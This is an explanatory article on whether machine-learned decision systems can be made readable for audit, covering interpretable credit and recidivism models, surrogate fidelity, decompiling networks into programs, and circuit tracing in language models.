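# Can a machine-learned algorithm be shown in readable form for independent audit? The technical and legal limits

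## What is "the algorithm" in a machine-learned system?

In mathematics, an algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as the steps of long division. In public debate, people use the word more loosely, so "the algorithm" that ranks posts or turns down a loan means the whole system that produces the result. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which four British regulators work together on digital markets, also uses the looser sense. Its paper *Auditing algorithms* covers any system that processes data automatically, from simple statistical models to machine learning.

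In machine learning, programmers write a program that adjusts a set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a body of examples, instead of writing the decision rule themselves. Those numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code around them then determine what the system does.

People who demand insight into an algorithm usually want a version they can read, a record of how it changes, and access for an independent auditor or tribunal to review what it did. For a conventional program, the source code, meaning the instructions that programmers wrote, largely meets the first demand. A learned system's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which the source code does not contain.

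### The parts of a learned system

One very small program, *microgpt* by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, contains nearly all the parts. It is a complete language model, a program that learns to continue text, in 200 lines of Python. Its training data is a list of 32,000 names. In training, the program takes one name at a time, measures how badly it predicts each next character, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over 1,000 of these steps, the error measure falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). That is roughly the improvement from a blind guess among 27 characters to a guess among eleven. The model's structure fixes the number of weights, 4,192, and the order in which the program multiplies and adds them.

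*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes Karpathy's opening comment in the file, which includes the line "This file is the complete algorithm." He is right in the programmer's sense, but the file contains none of the 4,192 trained values. Running the file produces them, and the same 200 lines would produce different values from a different list of names.

The training procedure shows what the developers optimised. A lender that trains a model to predict repayment will end up with a different model from one that trains it to predict profit, even if both use the same records. The training data shows which cases the model could learn from and which groups hardly occur in it, but not what the model learned from them. Developers often don't release this data. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, an entry on a model by the French company Mistral AI, records that the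 weights can be downloaded but that no information is available on the data used in the main phase of training.

A model's structure is easier to obtain. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives the type of network, the number of weights (119 billion, of which 6.5 billion are active at a time) and the kinds of input, text and images. Such a description lets a reader rule a few things out. A credit model that has no input for nationality cannot use nationality directly, although a postcode may partly indicate it. Predicting how the model will treat a given applicant also requires the weights.

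The system also includes the code that runs the model, which converts raw input into numbers, feeds them through the network and converts the result back. This code can contain faults. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) tested models that stand in for a slow calculation of how much each generator in a power grid should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. They described the same grid in different ways, for instance by renumbering its junctions, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. For one released model, GridSFM-Open, the answer changed by more than a very strict tolerance under twelve of thirteen kinds of re-description. They traced the first discrepancies to code that prepares the data before the network starts: an indexing bug and three choices that depended on ordering or on numerical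 noise. A reviewer who studied only the weights would have missed the bug. The pattern of passes and failures stayed the same when Peng and Nair replaced the trained weights with random numbers. However, training made most of the discrepancies larger, and they have not tested a repaired model, so the diagnosis is incomplete.

Settings and written instructions are the easiest part to read. Mistral AI's download page *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends running the model's weights with a separate program, vLLM, and gives a launch command with options for how to split up text and recognise calls to outside tools. In a credit system, the cut-off score is a setting. Operators of language models also write instructions in ordinary prose, which the model receives before the user's text. A company can change these quickly without changing the weights, and in July 2026 Mistral AI announced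 a product that keeps versions of them for its customers.

Finally, filters check what goes into a model or what comes out. Some are lists of forbidden words. Others, such as the safety classifier with three billion weights that Mistral AI released in August 2026, are themselves learned models and present the same difficulty to a reader. Filters can also differ between customers. When Mistral AI announced its Large 4 model in October 2026, it offered selected partners and public authorities a version with fewer moderation limits, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026). A review of the public version would not establish how the partners' version behaves.

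Any offer to open "the algorithm" is therefore ambiguous until someone says which of these parts it includes. The same is true of releases, such as the ranking code that the social network X has published.

### One credit decision, worked three ways

Take a lender that looks at three facts: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and the number of payments the applicant has missed. (The figures are invented.) A programmer could write the rule by hand:

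```
if missed >= 2: return 0
if debt > 0.5 * income: return 0
return 1
```

A score of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. An applicant with an income of 32, a debt of 12 and one missed payment passes both tests, since 12 is less than 16, and scores 1. Anyone who can follow the three lines knows how the lender will treat any applicant, and can dispute the rule, for example by asking why it uses two missed payments and not three.

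Suppose the lender trains a formula on its old loans instead. The programmer decides only its shape, one weight for each fact, and training supplies the values:

```
score = 0.05 * income - 0.10 * debt - 0.70 * missed
```

The lender approves scores of zero or above. The same applicant now scores 1.60 − 1.20 − 0.70 = −0.30, so the lender refuses the loan. Although the rule is learned, a person can still read it. One missed payment weighs as much as 7,000 euros of debt, and the applicant would have got the loan with 3,000 euros less debt or 6,000 euros more income. Researchers build some larger models to keep this property (readable models). The source code alone would have helped little, because it has a place for each weight but not the values. A reader could not tell from it whether missed payments count for much, or even whether they count against the applicant.

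A neural network has intermediate sums, called units, between the facts and the score. In the small network below, each of the three units computes a weighted sum of all three facts and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

```
a = max(0,  0.10*income - 0.20*debt - 0.50*missed)
b = max(0, -0.05*income + 0.10*debt + 1.00*missed)
c = max(0,  0.05*income + 0.05*debt - 2.00*missed)
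score = 1.0*a - 0.5*b - 1.0*c
```

For the same applicant, the units are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the score is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the lender refuses again. With 4,000 euros more income, the score rises to 0.1 and the lender approves. If the applicant's debt doubles to 24, the score drops to −1.7. An extra 4,000 euros of income then lowers it further, to −1.8, because unit *a*, the main route by which income raised the score, is now zero.

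The effect of income in this model depends on the debt and the missed payments, and it can't be read from any one of the twelve weights. To state the complete rule, a reader has to write a separate formula for every combination of units that are on and off. The number of combinations can reach eight with three units, 1,024 with ten and over a million with twenty. Many of them never occur for real applicants, but the reader has to find out which ones do.

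This network is already written as code, and none of it is secret. Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, proposed that machine learning should produce models as source code that engineers can read and correct. He warned that "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model," and he expected the early results to look like his own sample, in which functions named with random letters and digits each take up to nine unnamed numbers.

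### The length of a printed model

Mistral Large 4 gives an idea of the scale. Its weights have been free to download since 29 October 2026, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports, and Exame takes the total from the company's technical documentation: 1.05 trillion. At 5,000 numbers to a page, the printout runs to

1,050,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 210,000,000 pages.

That makes 420,000 volumes of 500 pages. Someone who read a page a minute, day and night, would need about 400 years to finish them. Karpathy's 4,192 weights would fit on one page.

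The model uses only some of its weights at each step. It has 128 specialised sub-networks and uses four of them at a time, plus one that is always on. Exame reports 49 billion active weights, while news.at, citing the model card, reports about 52 billion. Either way, the weights used in a single step would fill some ten million pages, and the selection can change at the next step.

A long text can still be readable. A telephone directory of 210 million pages would be tedious but legible, because every entry means something on its own. The same is true of each weight in the lender's one-line formula, but not of the weights in even the twelve-weight network. The page count shows how many such weights there are.

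### Four readers and their questions

The DRCF observes that different parties need different assurance. Developers want feedback, regulators want to verify that a system is lawful, and users may want the details behind a decision about them. Four readers matter most for outside review.

| Reader | Question | In the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person: someone about whom, or to whose detriment, the system acted | Why did I get this result, and what would have changed it? | Would 3,000 euros less debt have been enough? |
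| The public | What does the system do to people in general, and whom does it favour? | Does the lender refuse young borrowers more often? |
| Auditor | Does the system meet a stated standard, including in cases that have not come up yet? | Can a higher income ever lower the score? |
| Tribunal | What happened in this case, under which version, and did it breach a duty? | Which weights did the lender apply on 5 March? |

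The same disclosure is rarely useful to all four, since an applicant can do little with twelve weights and an auditor needs more than the reasons for one refusal. Sometimes, though, a finding that required deep access can be stated in one sentence that anyone can use. For example, the DRCF cites the Australian competition regulator, which inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

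The questions also extend to the process around the model, which the DRCF calls the "decision architecture". This process may include a human who reviews the result before it takes effect. If a lender's staff overrule the model's score in a third of cases, a tribunal that has only the model does not have the full process that produced the lender's decisions.

### Levels of access and kinds of log

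Black-box access is permission only to send inputs and see outputs. An outsider can sometimes get a similar view without special permission from the owner. In 2021, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* used 100 automated accounts to watch videos on TikTok and observed what the service recommended to them. White-box access is permission to run the model and inspect its weights and internal activity.

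In the credit example, an auditor with black-box access to the one-line formula who knows its form and sees the scores can recover the weights with three queries. An income of 10 with no debt and no missed payments returns 0.5, so the weight on income is 0.05, and the other two weights follow in the same way. If the lender returns only yes or no, the auditor needs more queries and can recover only the ratios between the weights. Black-box testing of the network can mislead. An auditor who happens to test only applicants with debts below a third of their income will find that more income helps in every test. With white-box access, the same auditor can see from the weights that unit *a* stops contributing at higher debts, and can test applicants in that range.

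A reader who has the source code but not the weights lacks white-box access, because they cannot run the model that made the decision. If the weights are downloadable, anyone with the hardware can have white-box access to the model. According to news.at, all the examples in the model card for Mistral Large 4 use eight graphics processors. But a reader cannot tell from the download which instructions and filters a company has added in a live service, and a complaint will normally be about the live service.

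Access of either kind concerns the system as it stands on the day of the inspection. For the past, a reviewer depends on logs. A change log is a dated record of what someone altered between versions of a system. An action log is a dated record of what the running system received, produced and did. For the lender's one-line formula, the entries might read:

- Change log: 3 March, version 2. Weight on missed payments changed from −0.70 to −0.35.
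- Action log: 5 March, 10:14, version 2. Income 32, debt 12, missed 1. Score 0.05. Approved.

If the lender had refused another applicant with identical figures on 1 March, the action log would show the two results and the version that produced each. Only the change log would show why the results differed, but even a perfect change log would not be evidence that the lender ever scored either applicant.

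Change logs work well for the parts that people write. *Lessons From Microgpt* draws its lessons from the revision history of Karpathy's file, where each edit changes code that a programmer can read. Change logs are less useful for weights. If the lender retrains the small network, all twelve weights may change at once, and an entry listing every old and new value would be complete but wouldn't show an applicant, or most auditors, what the lender now does differently.

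## Can a model be built so that people can read it?

Developers can build readable models for many decisions about people, as long as the inputs are facts such as age, income or the number of past arrests. As with the lender's one-line formula, the developer fixes a simple form and training fills it in. But a formula with one weight per fact is too rigid to represent, for example, that the second missed payment matters more than the first. Other readable forms can, but they need more text or more graphs.

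### Trees, rule lists, points tables and curves

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Most programs learn a tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates the outcomes in the training data, split the records by the answer, repeat this within each group, and then prune the branches that help little. They don't revise earlier questions, so the tree can grow much larger than necessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. A large tree is readable only in principle, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limited theirs to six levels because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

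A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first match decides. The lender's hand-written rule has this form, and a program called CORELS can learn such a list from data. It looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

The developer chooses λ. At 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS finds the best list without trying them all, because its designers proved theorems that exclude large groups of lists at once. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute and returned this model, which Rudin prints in full:

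```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:            predict arrest within 2 years
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:          predict arrest
else:                                        predict no arrest
```

A points table assigns a few whole numbers, which the user adds up. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. Intensive care units use one called 2HELPS2B, which, as *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes, estimates the risk of a seizure from the patient's history and five patterns in a recording of brain activity. To learn a table from data, the program RiskSLIM searches for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10 and penalises every item that gets a number other than zero. One of its tables estimates whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again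 within three years:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests reach a second threshold | 1 |
| Prior arrests for local ordinance offences | 1 |
| Age at release 18 to 24 | 1 |
| Age at release 40 or over | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 23 with no prior arrests has one point, because only the fourth item applies, and his risk is 50%. The table gives only the risk, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. If the authorities supervised everyone at 50% or above (an invented rule), he would be supervised. If he had left at 25, he would have had zero points and a risk of 26.9%, and he would not have been supervised. He can see that his age alone made the difference, and he can object to that. He can also check the risk row with a calculator,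 because the percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total)), in which each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

An additive model gives each input a curve, reads the curve's height at the input's value, and adds up the heights to get a score. In the lender's case, the curve for debt might be flat up to 10,000 euros and drop steeply after that. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It trains many very small trees, each using only one input, and adds up the trees for each input to get its curve. It can also include a few pairs of inputs, each drawn as a surface. The complete model is then a set of graphs in which a reader can look up how much each input contributed to a score.

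### Curves as source code

Curves learned from trees are often jagged, and two people may read the same graph differently. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (Ravina, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces each curve with a few straight segments. A program takes about 100 candidate points from the data and searches for the few where joining the segments keeps them closest to the original curve. Each curve can then be written in one or two lines of code.

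Their example uses the Broward County records, which the news organisation ProPublica collected when it investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The code is a new model trained on those records, not the company's formula. Two of its curves have these points:

```
age:             (18, 3.13)    (21, 0.5914)   (46, -0.7206)
prior offences:  (0, -0.8415)  (1, -0.4452)   (38, 2.146)
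```

At 18, a defendant's age adds 3.13 to the score. At 21 it adds 0.59, and from 46 onwards it subtracts 0.72. The three years from 18 to 21 make a difference of 2.54. A defendant would have to go from no prior offences to about 22 to gain that much on the second curve, which uses a logarithmic scale. Anyone who thinks the model gives youth too much weight can identify the number responsible.

Programmers can also review the model line by line like other code, merge one colleague's new age curve with another's correction, and keep every version. If someone lowers 3.13 to 2, the change log shows exactly which defendants get a lower score and by how much, unlike the list of old and new weights for the lender's retrained network. Ravina and colleagues suggest that a user might cap the effect of prior offences for policy reasons, or delete an input. Deleting an input after training may remove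 bias better than leaving it out from the start, because a model trained without it can pick up the same bias from related inputs. For this one family of models, Ravina and colleagues achieved much of what Juliano hoped for when he proposed that machine learning should produce source code.

They also measured the loss of accuracy and compared the code with both the additive model it came from and a black-box forest, a large collection of trees that can combine inputs freely.

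| Task and measure | Black-box forest | Additive model | Code, five segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (AUC, higher is better) | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| Credit risk score (error, lower is better) | 3.128 | 3.495 | 3.494 |
| Web search ranking (NDCG, higher is better) | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.441 |
| Chrome Web Store ranking (NDCG, higher is better) | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.454 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. NDCG measures how well a ranking puts the most relevant items first. In the first three tasks, turning the curves into code barely reduced accuracy. The code's error was 12% higher than the forest's in credit, and its ranking score was 9% lower in web search, but those losses arose earlier, when the developers stopped the inputs from interacting. Only the Chrome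 Web Store model became noticeably less accurate in the conversion, and two erratic curves accounted for about half of that loss. Ravina and colleagues regard a curve's failure to convert well as a useful warning that it had no readable meaning. That is reasonable, but the erratic curves did help to predict what users clicked on.

### Rudin's argument and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rest only on readable models. Her main objection to adding an explanation to a black box afterwards is that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, or else it could replace the model. COMPAS illustrates several of her practical objections. It needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one mistake. The rule list above needs only age, sex and prior offences, and Rudin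 reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see in a readable model.

Rudin argues that readable models can predict as well as unreadable ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, though most developers would disagree. In a project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%, and her team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and training again. She also argues from theory that a finite set of records usually can't single out one best model, so many different models fit almost equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This makes an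 accurate readable model probable but doesn't guarantee one or show how to find it. Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and takes knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts who can do it.

She proposes putting the burden on the seller. The law would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

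Recent comparisons on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, mostly support her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for an EBM on a health survey. Among the black-box competitors, XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many interacting trees, reached 0.8430 and 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables, reached 0.8440. The EBM scored the 88,413 people in the test set in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), which covers 40 datasets, the EBM had the best average rank of six methods, 2.75, compared with 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost, both black boxes. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling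 Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an EBM also beat XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, with an average rank of about 2.3 against 3.3. However, the researchers used a black box, a large pretrained model, to choose which inputs the EBM should combine.

The EBM achieved these ties, but among readable models it is one of the harder ones to read. A person can follow each of its graphs, but may have to consult dozens of them, some of them surfaces, for one decision. Simpler models are slightly less accurate. In the comparison of 40 datasets, the two more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 in average AUC. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests a model called CALM, which avoids surfaces by letting an input have different curves for different groups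 of cases. In one set of 14 datasets, it matched or beat XGBoost on three and lost on eleven. It typically closed only about a third of the gap between plain additive models and XGBoost.

A developer also can't easily tell in advance which readable form to choose. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas performed best, and straight-line models performed worst. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most decisions about loans or release, they found no consistent ranking. Methods that aim for very short models also took much longer to train. A lender that tries only one readable method and finds it worse than a black box has therefore not shown that the black box is necessary.

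In credit, whether a readable model can match a black box can depend on the exact task. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, ran a competition in 2018 in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin, whose group won a prize with an additive model, reports no difference in accuracy between the readable and the black-box entries. But when Ravina and colleagues used data from the same competition to predict a risk score, the black-box forest had a clear advantage.

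For images, text and sound, the accuracy objection is much stronger. The readable forms all rely on inputs that mean something on their own, which a single pixel doesn't, and a rule about one pixel would fail as soon as the camera moved. Words are little better, because their meaning depends on the words around them. Rudin accepts that readability is hard even to define for images, but her group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. One such network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks came close to the accuracy of the ones they were adapted from. A person can check which parts were compared, but an ordinary network with unreadable weights still computes the resemblance, so nobody can follow the complete decision rule.

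### Whether readers notice a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can follow a model catch its errors, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Some models used two facts about a flat and others used eight. Every participant saw the same flats with the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

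In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, although it was more accurate than they were. The model priced an unusual flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because the bathrooms alone added over a million dollars. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

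In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and this time those who saw the model's weights corrected its error as well as those who did not. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, they told half of the 800 participants that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared with this warning and returned without it.

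These participants were lay people pricing flats with one kind of model, and a credit officer or a judge may behave differently. Later studies with other designs had broadly similar results. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) calculated how far it was rational for participants to rely on the model, given what they already believed, and found that readable models can lead people to rely on them too much. *What do we even know about interpretability?* (Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman) showed people one model either as a set of rules or as a points score. The two were logically equivalent, but people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole numbers with fractions, people behaved much as they did with the rules, so the whole numbers that make a score easy to use may also lead people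 to trust it too much.

One mildly favourable result comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), in which 280 people predicted demand for bicycles. Those with a readable model had an average error of 108.8, against 115.9 for those with a black box. The difference is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 42 and 54).

All these participants used a model to make a decision, whereas an auditor reads one to find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model as an auditor would when they designed the experiment. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice a small flat with several bathrooms, and built their test around that error. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. So the experiments are evidence against relying on the loan officer to catch a readable model's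 mistakes, but not against giving the model to an auditor.

### Why an owner may still withhold a readable model

A short model is easy to copy, which gives its developer a reason to keep it secret. Three queries were enough to recover the lender's one-line formula, and a competitor who copies a rule list saves the cost of developing it. Rudin thinks, based on the documentation for COMPAS, that people could read the model if the company did not keep it secret. In 2018 she suggested paying developers a lump sum and releasing such models to the public. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) accept that companies will want to keep their models secret, and fear that companies will stay with black boxes if using an interpretable model means revealing it.

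Honest explanations reveal the model. If a lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars and gives that reason to an applicant, a competitor posing as the applicant learns the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues propose adding true but unnecessary conditions to the explanation. The lender would tell a refused 19-year-old that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with incomes below 5,000 dollars. They consider this faithful because the lender could split its rule in two, one for people up to 20 and one for older people, without changing any decision. Their program chooses the extra conditions so that each explanation covers as few other people as possible.

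However, the applicant may conclude that it is worth trying again at 21, when the lender would still refuse them. An auditor who has only these explanations is in the same position as the competitor, and needs many more explanations to work out a one-line rule.

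## Can an unreadable model be translated after training?

Auditors often have to examine a model that wasn't designed to be readable, and for text and images there may be no readable alternative. Someone then has to translate the model after training. The crudest method fits a simpler model to the original model's outputs. More ambitious methods use the weights, either to recover a program that does the same job or to trace how the network produces a particular output.

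### Fitting a simpler model to the outputs

To build a surrogate, a developer runs the model on many inputs, records its decisions, and trains a decision tree to predict them. In the lender's case, the tree learns to predict whom the model approves, whether or not they repaid. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the model agree, measured on inputs that weren't used to train the tree. This requires only black-box access, so an outside auditor can do it too if the lender allows enough queries.

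A fidelity of 95% sounds high, but over a million decisions the surrogate misdescribes

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50,000.

A surrogate with 99% fidelity still misdescribes 10,000 of a million decisions. A useless surrogate can also have high fidelity. If a lender approves 950,000 of a million applicants, a decision tree that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95% but is wrong about every refusal. An auditor therefore needs separate figures for approvals and refusals, and preferably for each group of applicants whose treatment is in dispute.

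A surrogate can also miss the oddest thing about a model. Take the lender's three-unit network and applicants who have missed no payments. If their income is more than twice their debt, unit *b* is zero and the score is 0.05 × income − 0.25 × debt. Otherwise the score is negative. The network therefore applies one rule to these applicants, which is to approve anyone whose debt is at most a fifth of their income. If 95% of applicants have missed no payments, a surrogate that consists of this rule alone has a fidelity of at least 95%.

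Someone who reads this surrogate will conclude that missed payments don't matter. In the original model, however, an applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 12 scores −1.2 with a clean record and 0.1 with one missed payment, so the lender refuses the applicant with the clean record and approves the one who missed a payment. This is hard to defend, but it affects too few applicants to lower the surrogate's fidelity much.

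A larger tree might reveal the problem, but it would be harder to read. As Rudin objected, a surrogate that made no errors could replace the model. The fidelity figure also holds only for the kind of applicants on whom the developer measured it, so if the lender starts advertising to students, someone has to measure it again. Even where the tree and the model give the same outputs, they may reach them differently. If income and postcode are correlated in the data, the tree may use postcode where the model uses income. A translator has to look inside the model to find out which it uses.

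### Recovering a program from the weights

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn trained networks into short Python programs without human help. They used small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then rewrites that network's weights in the simplest equivalent form, since many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

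Next, MIPS records the values that the memory takes. When the network added binary numbers, 10,000 recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the result and the carry. Once MIPS has labelled the clusters, it can replace the network with a table that gives the next state for every state and input, and search for the shortest formula that reproduces the table. With clearer names for the variables, the core of its program for binary addition is:

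```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The program uses the method of adding and carrying that children learn at school. The researchers also used a proof tool to verify that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those it was never tested on, which is an assurance that black-box testing cannot give an auditor.

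MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The 62 were favourable cases, because Michaud and colleagues picked several kinds of function they expected networks to learn easily and dropped every task the network had not learned perfectly. Some failures had only a few wrong entries in the table. Others occurred because the network's memory held a continuous quantity, as when it had to track which of two digits was more common. The rewriting step also made programs much more readable. Without it, the program for summing the last five numbers was full of constants such as 190 and 483, whereas with it the program stores five numbers and adds them up.

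Most language models are transformers, a kind of network in which each word can draw on information from the words before it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small, ordinarily trained transformers into programs. They first wrote every path through the network as lines of a program. This step is exact if the network meets a technical condition, but the program grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed whatever had little effect on the answers, which left three lines that count the characters and favour the one with the highest count.

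The method succeeded on eight of eleven tasks such as copying and sorting, and on nine of seventeen formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, for example that every opening bracket has a closing one. A translation counted as successful if the short program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of test inputs, so it could still differ from the model on up to one input in ten.

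All the successful translations came from models that kept working on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. Huang and colleagues could not translate any of the six models that failed on longer inputs. They suspect that these models had learned a collection of shortcuts for which no short program exists. This is bad news for auditors, who most need to understand models that rely on shortcuts. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, given the variety of its training data, though simple programs might exist for some of its individual skills.

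Developers can make the translation easier by changing the network before they train it. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer in which some parts only fetch a number from elsewhere in the list and others only do arithmetic, usually on two numbers. During training, each part gradually comes to use some inputs and ignore the rest. The programs they extracted were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but could be hard to read at first. To determine whether exactly one of two bits is 1, one program subtracted 0.41 from each bit, multiplied the results together, multiplied that by 3.57, and subtracted 0.61. Algebra software reduced the complete program to x + y − 2xy. This approach can't translate a network that a lender already uses, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on small models.

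How a network was made also affects whether it can be translated. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2026) examined a network that plays the video game Breakout. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without any training, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, separately translated the network into Python from its weights and the rules of the game, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

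The results were much poorer for networks that had learned by trial and error. The team trained networks on three new games and asked Astra what each one did. Astra usually identified where objects appear on the board, which a person can also see from a simple heat map of the first layer, but it mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it identified the nine holes but described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand there and do nothing. These results are preliminary, because Goworek and colleagues did the work in three days with code written mainly by the two language models they were testing. Still, they fit the other evidence that a network designed as a program can be turned back into one, but that training rarely produces a network with such a clear structure.

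### Tracing circuits in language models

Nobody expects to translate a whole language model into a short program, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study parts of one. They examine the model's weights and internal activity to try to work out which computations produce a particular behaviour.

A single unit in such a network usually responds to several unrelated ideas, probably because the model has to represent more ideas than it has units and so spreads each idea over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the first network's activity as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or the start of an acronym. A circuit is a group of features or units that together produce a behaviour.

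Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used features to build a replacement for a large part of a language model in *Circuit Tracing*. It used up to ten million features for a small research model with 18 layers, and up to 30 million for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best surrogate for the small model had a fidelity of 50%, meaning that it predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because the researchers left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or at least 80% confident.

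To explain a single output, they add the replacement model's errors back in, so that its output matches the original model's exactly for that prompt. They also hold constant which earlier words the model draws on. Then they draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model correctly completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path ran through features for the word's first letter to features that promote the answer "DAG".

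The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The researchers kept only the most influential parts, which typically cut the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and lost about 20% of the explained behaviour. The reduced graph often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which they sorted into groups by hand.

Such a graph is a hypothesis, because the replacement may reach the same word through different steps than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model. If the graph for the acronym is right, suppressing the features for "Digital" should make an answer that starts with D less likely. They report that the effects generally went in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

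The main limitation of the graphs is that they show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it, which for many prompts is the most important part. According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on AI research, the method gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. Each of those successes describes how the model produced one word of one answer. Anthropic has since released tools that let anyone draw the graphs for models with downloadable weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs reveal a model's steps "(partially)". An auditor can use them to investigate a suspicious answer, but not to certify the model.

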